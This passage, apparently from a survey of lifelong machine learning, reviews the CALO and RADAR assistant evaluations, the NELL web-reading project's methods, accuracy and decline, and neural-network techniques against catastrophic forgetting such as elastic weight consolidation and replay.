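The designers made the program cautious, preferring to leave a box empty rather than guess badly. If $p$ is the chance that a guess is right, guessing saves time only when

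$$p\,c_{\text{approve}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{repair}} < c_{\text{type}}$$

where the three costs are the time it takes to approve a correct entry, to repair a wrong one, and to type the entry by hand. Suppose these are 1, 16 and 6 seconds. The program should then fill in the box only if it is more than two-thirds sure. A wrong guess costs the user more than no guess at all, so an assistant that is still learning can easily be worse than no assistant.

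### The yearly test

Every year, after CALO had spent some time with its user, evaluators gave it 153 questions of the kind an administrative assistant might have to answer. Most concerned what it had learned about the user's working life. The evaluators tracked improvement from year to year and how much of the score came from learning in the wild rather than from knowledge developers had built in.

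CALO's scores do not seem to be public. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, a retrospective on the project, describes itself as the first published discussion of the attempt to measure CALO's learning. The project ran for its full term, so CALO presumably did well enough to satisfy DARPA, but without the scores outsiders cannot tell how much of its performance came from learning.

Freed and colleagues published a test of RADAR in which volunteers took over organizing a fictional four-day academic conference from someone who could no longer do it. Each volunteer had an inbox of 119 messages and a crisis to deal with, such as the loss of a block of rooms. After about two hours of training, they had two hours to fix the schedule, update the website and write a briefing. Outside evaluators wrote the key parts of the test, so the developers couldn't build RADAR around them, and scored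 the results from 0 to 1. The schedule counted for two-thirds of the score.

One group used a version of RADAR that had been through a period of simulated use, and another used the same software before it had learned anything. Both versions included everything programmers had built in by hand, so the difference in results measures only learning in the wild.

| What the volunteers used | Second year | Third year |
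|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office software | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| Ordinary office software and a human assistant | not run | 0.525 |
| RADAR, nothing learned | 0.509 | 0.534 |
| RADAR, after simulated use | 0.630 | 0.705 |

Learning added 0.121 to the test score in the second year and 0.171 in the third. Steinfeld and colleagues had set a goal of beating the human assistant by the fourth year, and RADAR did it in the third. This is a good result for a prediction with a deadline, and the test was much closer to real office work than anything Thrun or Ring had tried.

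Steinfeld and colleagues also report a second-year test with different volunteers, who scored 0.507 with ordinary software, 0.534 with untrained RADAR and 0.633 with trained RADAR. Learning added about 0.10, close to the other second-year figure. But volunteers using ordinary software scored far higher than those in the table, so untrained RADAR had almost no advantage. The evidence that learning helped therefore looks stronger than the evidence that the rest of the system did.

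That benefit grew 41% between the second and third years because the developers built a better learner and then gave it another period of practice. This is closer to how chatbots improve from one release to the next than to RADAR getting better through an extra year on the job. Freed and colleagues had predicted growth "from system improvements, not additional training".

The comparison with a human assistant is limited in a similar way, because the assistants were members of the experiment team who helped a stranger for two hours, with no time to learn how that person worked. The volunteers hadn't trained their copy of RADAR either. In the second year, junior members of the project had trained it.

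Most of the benefit in the second-year test came from the schedule and from copying it to the website. RADAR had learned facts such as the capacities of particular rooms and which of the fictional characters were likely to give up a reservation. New employees learn such facts in their first weeks and find them very useful. Learning them is different from becoming a better scheduler, and few of them would help at another university.

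### What the researchers did not measure

A test of this kind can show that a system learns from use, but not whether it retains old skills, uses them to learn new ones faster, or can keep learning for years with reasonable resources.

Forgetting was probably not a serious problem for most of CALO and RADAR. Adding a written procedure did not change the existing ones, and separate programs handled email, scheduling and forms, so learning in one did not overwrite the others. The classifiers that sorted email could have drifted as people and projects changed, and neither RADAR paper reports a test of old categories after new ones were added. Forgetting became central to DARPA's work on learning only with its later Lifelong Learning Machines program, which relied on neural networks.

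The same separation limited transfer. Learning to fill in a form for phone numbers did little to help RADAR write a briefing. The shared knowledge in CALO allowed some transfer, since a fact about who worked on a project could help with both email and meetings. The RADAR score measures how much the system improved with practice, not whether its tenth skill took less practice than its first. Freed and colleagues thought the biggest unknown was whether users would tolerate poor performance while the system learned, so slow early learning was still a problem in the third year.

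It is hard to say much about CALO's long-term use because there was so little of it. DARPA had expected the researchers to use the software themselves during development. But halfway through the project, CALO's task and calendar assistant still worked in a partly simulated office, where it could send real email but only simulate purchases. *Evaluating user-adaptive systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting problem for the scheduling program, whose researchers needed data from daily use but had no finished, deployed system to collect it from.

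### Siri and what else survived

CALO as a whole never became a product, but parts of the program outlasted its funding. The clearest case of learning after deployment was in the Army. SRI adapted a tool that learned by demonstration for the Command Post of the Future, the software officers used to plan and follow operations, and the Army sent it to Iraq in 2010. An officer could carry out a task such as assembling a routine report and, without a programmer, turn it into a general procedure that also worked for other dates or units, whereas an ordinary macro can only repeat the exact steps a user recorded. The tool was a modest version of what DARPA had originally promised, far short of eliminating large command staffs.

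The Navy used RADAR's method for sorting messages on maintenance reports for F/A-18 jets. On more than 6,500 reports, it identified the type of problem well ($F_1$ of 0.84, where 1 is perfect) and set the priority somewhat less well (0.72). Freed and colleagues report that these results led the Navy to adopt it quickly in working systems, but they don't say whether it kept learning there.

Siri is CALO's best-known outcome. Cheyer left the project in 2007 to help found the company, which SRI spun off that year. Apple bought it in 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone's operating system in 2011.

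It is much less clear that CALO's learning carried over to Siri. The retrospective on CALO's evaluation lists Siri among the project's spin-offs, and Cheyer's move links the two directly, but neither fact shows that Siri contained the programs that had learned from CALO's users. The best evidence would be a test like RADAR's, comparing the same version of Siri before and after one person had used it for months. Neither Siri's founders nor Apple seems to have published one.

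Siri is therefore good evidence that the research had commercial value, but only weak evidence that anyone had built an assistant that improves through daily work. Some of the smaller spin-offs came closer. Trapit, for instance, learned each reader's preferences and chose web articles to match, though that is a much narrower skill than learning to do a secretary's job.

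## The Never-Ending Language Learner, 2010–2018

CALO and RADAR could learn only from their users, which limited how fast they learned. For Tom Mitchell's next project, a group at Carnegie Mellon University chose the task of reading the web, which offered an almost unlimited supply of material. They started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, on January 12, 2010, and left it running day and night.

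*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) set NELL two tasks for every day, forever: to extract facts from web pages and add them to a structured collection, and to read better than the day before. Progress on the second task was unusually easy to check, because NELL was supposed to be able to go back to the previous day's text and extract more information from it, more accurately.

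Mitchell had argued since the robot work of the 1990s that machines should learn many things over a long life. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Never-Ending Learning* that nobody will truly understand learning, in machines or in people, without building programs that learn this way. Such programs would generate most of their own training examples and use what they had learned to learn more. They would also examine their own performance and choose new things to learn to avoid stalling. In the slides for one talk, Mitchell called raising a computer to read the web "a path toward disruptive AI progress".

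The plan relied on repetition. A program that understands very little English can still work out that Pittsburgh is a city if enough pages mention the mayor of Pittsburgh, list it next to Boston, or give its population. A fact that appears once, in a complicated sentence, is much harder to extract.

### One cycle

NELL started from an ontology, a list of the categories and relations it should look for. People wrote this list. In 2010 it had 123 categories, such as cities, birds and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples. For text, NELL had 500 million English web pages, containing about two billion sentences, and it could also search the live web. A cycle went roughly like this for the category "city":

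1. The Coupled Pattern Learner (CPL) looks at the words around known cities in ordinary sentences. It learns patterns such as "mayor of X" and collects other phrases that fit them.
2. Coupled SEAL (CSEAL) searches the web for several known cities at once and looks for lists and tables that contain them. The other entries are probably cities too.
3. The Coupled Morphological Classifier (CMC) looks only at the phrase itself, including its capital letters and word endings. A name that ends in "burgh" is likely to be a city.
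4. The Rule Learner (RL) ignores text and looks for regularities in what NELL has already stored. One of its rules said that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball, with a probability of 0.95. It ran once every ten cycles.
5. Each component proposes candidate facts, with a probability for each. A program called the Knowledge Integrator promotes the best-supported candidates to "beliefs", the researchers' word for statements that NELL treats as true.
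6. The components retrain on the larger set of beliefs, and the next cycle begins.

The Knowledge Integrator followed a fixed rule. It promoted a candidate if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if more than one component proposed it. CPL calculated its probabilities with the formula

$$1 - 0.5^{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of learned patterns that had picked out the phrase. Three patterns give 0.875, which is not enough on its own, and four give about 0.94. CSEAL used the same formula for lists and tables.

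Agreement between components is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If two components are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same candidate only 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 10%. Carlson and colleagues therefore chose components that use different evidence: the surrounding sentence, the layout of a page, and the spelling of the phrase.

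The cycle approximates expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between using the current readers to guess which facts are true and retraining the readers as if the guesses were right. NELL could not evaluate every possible statement, because its tens of millions of phrases could form about $10^{17}$ of them, so each component proposed a limited number of its best candidates in each cycle.

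### Semantic drift

When a program trains on its own output, small errors can compound into serious ones, a problem researchers call semantic drift. Suppose CPL finds that "visited X" often appears with known cities, and uses the pattern to find more. It finds Madrid and Lisbon, but also Einstein, since people visited him too. If it adds Einstein to the list of cities, the next cycle looks for the words that usually surround "Einstein" and learns the pattern "the theories of X", which brings in Newton and Darwin. After a few more cycles the category is full of scientists, although each step looked reasonable given the one before.

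NELL's main defense was to learn many categories at once and make them constrain each other. Its ontology could state, for instance, that nothing is both a city and a person:

$$\forall x:\ \text{city}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{person}(x)$$

If NELL already lists Einstein as a person, this constraint stops the Knowledge Integrator from adding Einstein to the cities. It also gives CPL negative examples that nobody had to label. Every known person counts as a non-city, so if "visited X" appears with 50 known cities and 40 known people, CPL can drop the pattern as too general before it produces more errors.

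NELL also checks the categories of the things a relation connects. The relation "city is in country" accepts only a city in the first position and a country in the second, so NELL can't use it to record that Einstein is in Germany. Mitchell and colleagues listed three more kinds of constraint in 2015: components that judge the same phrase should agree, anything in a narrow category must also belong to the wider one (every beverage is a food), and the rules NELL learns should hold among its beliefs. By then NELL had more than 2,500 learning tasks, linked by over a million constraints.

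The researchers call this coupled semi-supervised learning. It is semi-supervised because the learner has a few labeled examples and a great deal of unlabeled text, and coupled because it trains many functions together, so that progress on one limits the mistakes it can make on the others. Mitchell and colleagues considered coupling the main reason that NELL could learn thousands of functions from about a dozen examples each.

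The method can exclude a wrong answer only if the ontology has another category for it. NELL often listed computer scientists from other fields as machine learning authors because it had no category for, say, authors on human–computer interaction. The order of discovery also matters, because the 2010 version of NELL never removed a belief once it had promoted it. If it had first classified Einstein as a city, the same constraint would have kept it from later classifying him as a person.

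### The first 67 days

Carlson and colleagues reported on NELL after 67 days, in which it completed 66 cycles and promoted 242,453 beliefs. About 95% of these put something in a category, and the rest stated a relation between two things. More than half had support from more than one component. People did little during the run except approve or reject the rules that NELL's rule learner proposed, which took a few minutes at a time.

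Judges checked random samples of the beliefs and estimated that 74% were correct. They were fairly lenient about dates, and accepted facts that used to be true, such as the name of a team's former coach. The average hides a steady decline:

| Cycles | Beliefs promoted | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Each estimate comes from only 100 beliefs, but a fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be due to chance. Part of the decline was unavoidable because NELL found the easiest facts first. Carlson and colleagues also acknowledged that NELL's mistakes led it to learn more mistakes.

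In the clearest example, NELL's knowledge base listed cookies as a baked good, and CPL found that "cookies" often appears in the phrase "cookies are enabled in". CPL then treated "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies", which are files that websites leave on a computer, as a baked good. CMC had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it classified the phrase the same way. The two components were supposed to make different mistakes, but both made this one, so the Knowledge Integrator promoted "persistent cookies" to a belief.

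Drift also varied a lot between categories. Judges found no errors in the record-label samples from any period. For card games, the share judged correct fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while the number of new beliefs rose from 584 to 2,472. Casino spam had filled the category with phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Errors were compounding in some categories even though NELL's beliefs were still mostly correct overall.

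NELL succeeded at the first of its two daily tasks and had mixed results on the second. It added a few thousand facts and learned new patterns and rules in every cycle, but the new facts were less and less accurate. The paper calls the results promising and says that "much research remains to be done".

### Growth and accuracy to 2017

People often quoted NELL's total without saying that it included every statement the system was still considering. A statement counted as high-confidence only if one component gave it a probability of at least 0.9 or several components proposed it independently, much the same test as in 2010. The figures below come from the 2015 paper, its expanded journal version, *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), and Carnegie Mellon University's final report to DARPA and the Air Force, *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural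 Language* (2017).

| Date | Cycles completed | All stored beliefs | High-confidence beliefs | High-confidence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | not reported | 15 million | 350,000 | 2.3% |
| November 2014 | 886 | 89 million | 2 million | 2.2% |
| July 2017 | 1,064 | 117 million | 3.81 million | 3.3% |

The totals of 80 to 120 million consist mostly of weak candidate beliefs. The well-supported set was around 30 to 40 times smaller, though it grew more than tenfold in under five years.

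To test whether NELL was also reading better, Mitchell and colleagues retrained its components on the beliefs it had stored at different points in its history, then had each version read a large body of web text. People marked about 11,000 of the resulting statements, covering 18 categories and 13 relations, as right or wrong. The test excluded anything on which NELL had received human feedback, so NELL could not score well just by repeating corrections.

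In 2014, about 85% of NELL's ten most confident new statements per category or relation were correct, its best result so far. Earlier progress had been uneven, however, and the version from cycle 166 had done better than every version tested between cycles 261 and 731.

The second measure, mean average precision, covers the 1,000 statements NELL was most confident in for each category or relation, and is higher when correct statements rank above wrong ones. The usual calculation takes the share of statements correct so far at each correct statement in the ranking, then averages these shares. If the first and third of three statements are correct, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$. If the second and third are correct, it is $(1/2 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.58$. NELL's score rose from 0.30 to 0.55, according to the final report. A score of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of the statements were correct.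 The rise is substantial, but the final score leaves a lot of room for improvement.

This test is much better evidence of learning than a comparison of NELL's output in 2010 and 2017 would have been. The researchers added several components over those years, and a better program would have produced better output even if it had learned nothing. Retraining from each old set of beliefs largely isolates what NELL had accumulated, though not completely, because the newer components had also helped to collect the later beliefs. The tests for 2015 and 2016 also used the web as it was in those years, so their results are less comparable with the rest.

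### How much people helped

From the beginning, the researchers expected people to help correct NELL's mistakes. By November 2014 it had received 85,088 corrections, nearly all of which pointed out a false belief. That is about 1,467 a month, or 2.4 a month for each category and relation. In the first two years most corrections came from project members, and later most came from visitors to the website and NELL's Twitter followers.

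The corrections amount to about one for every thousand of the 89 million stored beliefs and about one for every 24 of the 2 million high-confidence beliefs. A correction can do more than fix one fact, because the false belief would otherwise have served as a training example in every later cycle.

The results from cycle 166 suggest that corrections improved NELL's accuracy. Between cycles 100 and 166, NELL received 31% of all the feedback it would get by late 2014. Mitchell and colleagues think this explains why its accuracy was unusually high just afterward and then fell back. Accuracy later recovered while the rate of correction declined, so it did not depend only on the amount of correction. But the papers report no parallel run without corrections, so we cannot tell how much NELL could have improved by itself. The closest comparison is the first 67 days, when NELL had hardly any help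 and the accuracy of its new beliefs fell.

### Inferred facts and invented relations

NELL could infer facts that it had not read. For example, one rule concluded that a player is in a league if the player's team is in that league. In the 2010 run, people approved 92% of the new rules. The rejected rules included one that would have placed any media company that is a blog in New York. A later component replaced RL, the original rule learner, and learned hundreds of thousands of rules by 2018. These rules also served as constraints, because a rule that links three relations limits which facts NELL can accept about each of them.

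NELL could also extend its own ontology. A component called OntExt took two categories, such as drugs and diseases, and collected sentences that mentioned a known member of each, like "Prozac may cause migraines". It grouped the phrases linking the two, and a group such as "may cause" became a possible new relation, in this case a drug's side effects. A trained classifier and then a person screened the proposals. This process added 62 relations, including which clothes go together and which foods can cause a disease. NELL then looked for examples of each new relation without further instructions, and found thousands of pairs of clothes, such as a tuxedo jacket and a tie.

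Proposing new relations was the part of NELL closest to Mitchell's thesis, since it gave the system something new to learn. It was also small in scale, because people had written most of the 461 relations NELL had by 2018 and had final approval over the rest. A later program proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as new relations, more than NELL's hardware and software could handle. In 2018 the researchers were still considering whether to let Twitter followers choose the most interesting ones.

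In 2013, Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta introduced the Never Ending Image Learner (NEIL), a sister project to NELL that learned from pictures. NELL then used it as one of its components. When NELL had to decide whether a phrase named a kind of bird, for example, NEIL judged the pictures that an image search returned for it. This worked only for things with a recognizable appearance, so it did not help with genres of music. NEIL had its own training procedure, separate from the one that retrained the other components. NEIL was useful to NELL because pictures are unlikely to mislead a system in the same way as text. For example, an image search for "persistent cookies" would probably have returned few baked goods. The published evaluations do not separate NEIL's contribution from those of the other components.

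### What the researchers thought was holding it back

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that NELL hardly monitored its own progress. It had found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred cycles, but it kept searching for more and did not detect that it had found no useful ones for a year. For "planet", where the right answers ran out even sooner, it proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". It also did not direct more effort to subjects where it was uncertain.

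NELL was also limited because parts of the program were "cast in stone", as the researchers put it. The routine that picked out noun phrases, for example, was fixed. If it split a phrase in the wrong place, every later component worked with the wrong phrase, and more reading could not correct the error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a never-ending learner needs "pervasive plasticity", meaning that as much of it as possible should be open to learning. Otherwise it will eventually stop improving until an engineer changes the fixed part. NELL also had no way to reason about time or space.

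Learning became harder for NELL as its knowledge base grew. It found "gladness" and "loneliness" early in its search for emotions because many pages mention them. Later it was left with rare words such as "cavilingness" and phrases that were not emotions. Because its method needed repetition, it did worst on the facts it had not yet learned. The researchers thought NELL needed to read individual sentences more deeply.

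A system like NELL can check whether its beliefs are consistent with each other and with what it reads, but it has no direct way to check whether they are true. NELL's developers asked under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent must also become more correct, and considered the question open.

Part of the answer is surprisingly neat. Suppose several components make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, and component $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Two components agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate at which they agree is

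$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

which can be rearranged as

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three components give three such equations for three unknowns. If the first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $2p_1 - 1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, so the first component is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. The calculation needs no labeled answers, but every component must do better than chance. This assumption rules out a second solution to the equations, in which every answer is reversed.

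NELL's components don't make fully independent errors, as the cookie mistake showed. When components make the same mistake, they agree with each other, which makes the accuracy estimates too high. Mitchell's group therefore developed a version that only assumes independent errors are more likely than shared ones. On 15 categories, its estimates were within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average. In 2015 the researchers wrote that NELL did not yet use this method but soon would, and they repeated the same sentence in 2018.

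Upgrades to the Knowledge Integrator were also slow. In 2015, the researchers said they were replacing it with a better algorithm, and in 2018 they listed the same replacement as future work. Jiang, Lowd and Dou criticized this part of the design in *Using Markov Logic to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base*, arguing that NELL and similar projects relied on rules of thumb rather than sound probabilistic inference. They proposed a cleaning method that used NELL's own confidence values and constraints but considered all the candidate facts together.

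### Russell's criticism

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell uses NELL to illustrate a circular problem. Reading requires knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading. A machine might escape this circle by learning from easy text before moving on to harder text. Russell writes that the machine tends to get worse at reading instead, because most of what it learns is wrong and these errors lead to more errors.

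Russell calls NELL probably the most ambitious project of this kind and accepts that some of its beliefs are accurate. But he writes that it "has confidence in only 3 percent of its beliefs" and depends on human experts to regularly remove false or meaningless ones, such as "Nepal is a country also known as United States".

By the researchers' own figures, 3% of the suggestions NELL stored passed its test for acceptance. This is a weak measure of failure, because NELL kept almost every suggestion its components made, so the share would have been low even if all the accepted beliefs had been correct. The accuracy of its most confident beliefs is a better measure of how well it read, and tests showed that this improved from 2010 to 2016. The human correction of its beliefs is a stronger reason to doubt NELL's success, because nobody showed that it would have improved without this help. By the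 researchers' count, however, the corrections were few and most of the later ones came from volunteers, so it is a little misleading to say that experts made them.

The downward spiral describes NELL's first 67 days well, and some categories, such as card games, very well, but it doesn't fit the following years. Constraints and corrections together were enough to reverse the decline, but NELL's score reached only 0.55 after nearly seven years.

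Russell and the researchers agree on a good deal. The basic idea of learning to read by reading seems right to Russell, though he suspects that no single breakthrough will make it work. His remedies in *Human Compatible* include supplying more knowledge by hand, representing more complex facts such as causes and beliefs, and handling uncertainty better. Some of these are also on the researchers' own list.

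### How it ended

The final report covers a contract that ran from October 2012 to April 2017 under a DARPA program on deep analysis of text. It claims that NELL's collection had grown "by an order of magnitude in size and in quality". The high-confidence set did grow by about that much, from 350,000 beliefs to 3,967,568, but the reading score did not quite double, so the claim about quality is wrong if quality means accuracy.

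The report identifies two problems as the hardest that remained. First, some statements, such as that someone is president, are true only for certain years, and NELL usually couldn't determine which years. Second, NELL accepted claims that appeared on many pages without assessing whether those pages were reliable. The group had published methods for both problems but still considered them unsolved.

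The second half of the contract went to a new program, micro-NELL, which read single sentences closely and used NELL's knowledge to resolve ambiguities. For example, to understand "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", a reader has to know that butterflies can have spots and that people don't use spots to catch things. The report found neural networks particularly attractive for this work. Some years later, language models acquired far broader knowledge by training directly on web text.

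Carnegie Mellon told the Air Force that there was "surprisingly little research" on never-ending learning, and gave NELL and NEIL as the only examples. The university had just won another DARPA grant to study whether NELL, NEIL and other systems could be combined into a store of common-sense knowledge.

NELL most likely stopped adding facts in 2018, after a little over eight years, though the researchers do not seem to have announced an end to its reading. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts NELL's beliefs as of cycle 1,115. NELL had completed 1,064 cycles by July 2017 and was finishing one about every six days, so it probably reached cycle 1,115 in the spring of 2018. By February 2019, users were asking why the project's server was down.

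### The five questions

NELL was a clearer example of learning after deployment than any earlier system. It learned from the reading it was built to do, and its accuracy on new statements rose over several years. Engineers also kept adding components, so only part of that improvement came from NELL's own learning.

NELL did not suffer catastrophic forgetting. Each cycle retrained its components on old and new beliefs together, which would have prevented the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's network. But some of the accumulated beliefs could be wrong, and the drop in accuracy after cycle 166 shows that training on them can make a system worse even if it forgets none of its training data.

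The evidence that NELL learned new things faster because of old ones is indirect. Its early categories gave it material for proposing new relations, and each new category provided negative examples for the others. But the evaluations followed 31 categories and relations from the original ontology, so they don't show whether a relation added in 2016 needed fewer examples or fewer cycles than one from 2010. The better evidence comes from other programs that used NELL's knowledge. The final report describes a neural network that drew on NELL's beliefs and beat the previous best results on a standard test of extracting people, places and events from text.

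NELL ran much longer than the other systems of its time, but its cycles became slower. It was supposed to read better each day, and at first it finished about one cycle a day. Between November 2014 and July 2017 it completed 178 cycles, or one every five or six days. The larger collection, the added components, or both may have caused the slowdown.

Several funders, including DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Air Force, Google and Yahoo, supported NELL in overlapping periods, so it kept running after its early grants ended. It seems to have continued for only about a year after the 2012–2017 contract ended. The beliefs it collected are still available to download, but the dataset is no longer updated.

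## Methods against forgetting in neural networks, 2013–2026

While NELL was running, neural networks became the dominant approach in AI, and the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen had found in 1989 became a problem again. In 2013, groups led by Rupesh Srivastava and Ian Goodfellow showed that modern deep networks, which are large and have many layers, also forgot old tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues date the rapid growth of continual learning research from then. When Chen and Liu revised their textbook in 2018, they added a chapter on continual learning in deep networks, which researchers had been actively studying for only two or three years.

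Thrun had asked whether the *n*-th thing is easier to learn than the first, and Ring wanted skills that build on other skills. Deep-learning researchers mostly asked the narrower question of whether a network could still do its first task after learning its fifth. They had a good reason, since a system can't build on skills it has lost. Thrun, SRI and Mitchell's group had largely avoided forgetting by keeping old data or using separate programs, but a deep network stores what it learns in the same weights. Forgetting is also easy to measure.

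A network can keep every old skill, though, without getting better at learning. Besides transfer and bounded resource use, van de Ven and colleagues want a continual learner to adapt quickly and tolerate noisy data. They add that positive backward transfer has been especially hard to achieve.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known way to protect old skills came from the AI company DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called it elastic weight consolidation (EWC). A large network can do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good setting for a new task close to the one it already has for the old task. EWC searches nearby by making some weights harder to change than others. While the network trains on new task B, it minimizes

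$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(w_i - w^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

where $w^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on old task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$ estimates how much the weight matters to task A, based on how strongly the network's answers respond to a small change in it. Near the bottom of the valley in task A's error, $F_i$ measures how steep the wall is in that direction. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

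Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, with $F_1 = 10$ and $F_2 = 0.1$. Task B's error is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$, so any two weights that add up to 4 solve it, and the error starts at 2. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each reaches 2. Task A's error then rises by about $\frac{1}{2}(10 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 1^2) = 5.05$. The table compares this with EWC at $\lambda = 1$ and with a penalty that gives both weights the average stiffness.

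| Training on task B | Final weights | Rise in task A's error | Task B's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 and 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.28 and 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC | 1.02 and 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

EWC works here only because task A hardly uses one of the weights, so that weight can take nearly all the change. If $F_2$ were also 10, the best compromise would leave task B's error at 1.39, not far below its starting value. A network that learns many unrelated tasks is likely to run into this problem, because more and more of its weights matter to some earlier task.

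Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on changing every weight preserved the first task but left too little capacity to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier attempts had reached reasonable results on two at most.

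A harder test used sets of ten Atari video games, which one network learned in turn, sometimes returning to a game it had played before. A score of 10 meant at least human level on all ten. Ordinary training never scored above 1, because the network could play only one game at a time. With EWC the network learned several games, but it did not match ten separate networks each trained on one game. Besides EWC, the agent had a network with about four times as many weights as the standard one, a few of them specific to each game, and a store of recent experience for each game it recognized.

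Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a weakness in EWC's estimate of each weight's importance. They took a network trained on one game and changed only the weights that the estimate marked as irrelevant. This should not have affected its play, but the score dropped as much as it did when they changed weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. EWC was therefore failing to protect some weights that the old task needed.

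Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed the basic result in a replication with the same title as the original paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on altered digit images and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the training data for a new task. It is older than EWC and closer to what Thrun did with Xavier's stored attempts. In its simplest form, the system saves some examples from each task. In generative replay, a second network learns to imitate the old data, so the system doesn't need to keep the originals.

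Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, tested a generative version that balanced old and new tasks with the formula

$$L = \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks so far. Each training step used 128 new images and 128 replayed ones, however many tasks had come before, so the cost of a step stayed the same. But those 128 images had to cover more and more tasks. By the fifth task, each of the four old ones got about 32 images per step. Van de Ven and colleagues think small amounts of replay can be enough because it takes less training to keep a skill than to learn it.

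Recent studies show that replay works better when the model keeps more old examples. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a model that predicts airflow around cars and adapts to 31 examples of a new kind. Keeping 10% of the old examples cut its errors on the old designs by 16–21%, compared with adapting without replay. Keeping half cut them by 30–35%, and keeping all of them by 36–42%. The number of examples kept mattered much more than the method used to choose them.

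Methods that store past experiences can still forget a skill once new experiences replace the old ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned four parking tasks, with 500,000 training steps on each. One algorithm kept its skill at perpendicular parking well into the later tasks. It stored its last million experiences, so those from the first task stayed in memory until step one million. New experiences then replaced them, and the skill faded. Two other algorithms showed signs of forgetting after task switches.

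Replay also works for language models, at least on a small scale. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) found that replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a model with two billion weights. Without replay, the model left out required clauses on earlier kinds of request and included settings that didn't exist.

### Growing and partitioned networks

Another way to protect an old skill is to stop training the weights that hold it. Progressive neural networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, freeze the network after each task and add a new one beside it. The new network receives signals from all the earlier ones, so it can use what they learned. Because it allows this transfer and old skills can't deteriorate, this method is the closest to Ring's CHILD. But the system grows with every task. After ten tasks it has ten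 networks and 45 sets of connections between them, and after a hundred tasks it has 4,950 sets.

Partitioning assigns part of a fixed-size network to each task. Context-dependent gating, for example, switches off a different random selection of units for each task, so the tasks mostly train different weights. Two tasks may still share some units, but far fewer than in an ordinary network.

Both methods need to know which task they face to choose the right part of the network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent partly solved this by building a simple statistical model of each game's screen and using it to recognize the game. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from each other, unlike many office tasks.

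### Why labels matter so much

Most tests of these methods divide an existing set of labeled images into a few tasks, as in the popular digit experiment with its five pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Van de Ven and Tolias noticed that researchers were using this test in ways that were not comparable, and that a method could do very well in one version and fail in another. They identified three versions:

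1. Task-incremental. The network is told which pair the image comes from, and only has to choose between two digits.
2. Domain-incremental. The network is not told the pair, but only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. With these pairs, that means deciding whether the digit is even or odd.
3. Class-incremental. The network has to name the digit, choosing from all ten.

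They ran the methods on all three versions with the same network, repeating each experiment 20 times. The figures are the average percentage of correct answers across all five pairs after training on the last one.

| Method | Pair given | Even or odd, pair not given | Which of ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one pair after another | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
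| Context-dependent gating | 99.1 | not possible | not possible |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| iCaRL, with 2,000 stored images | not run | not run | 94.6 |
| Training on all the data together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

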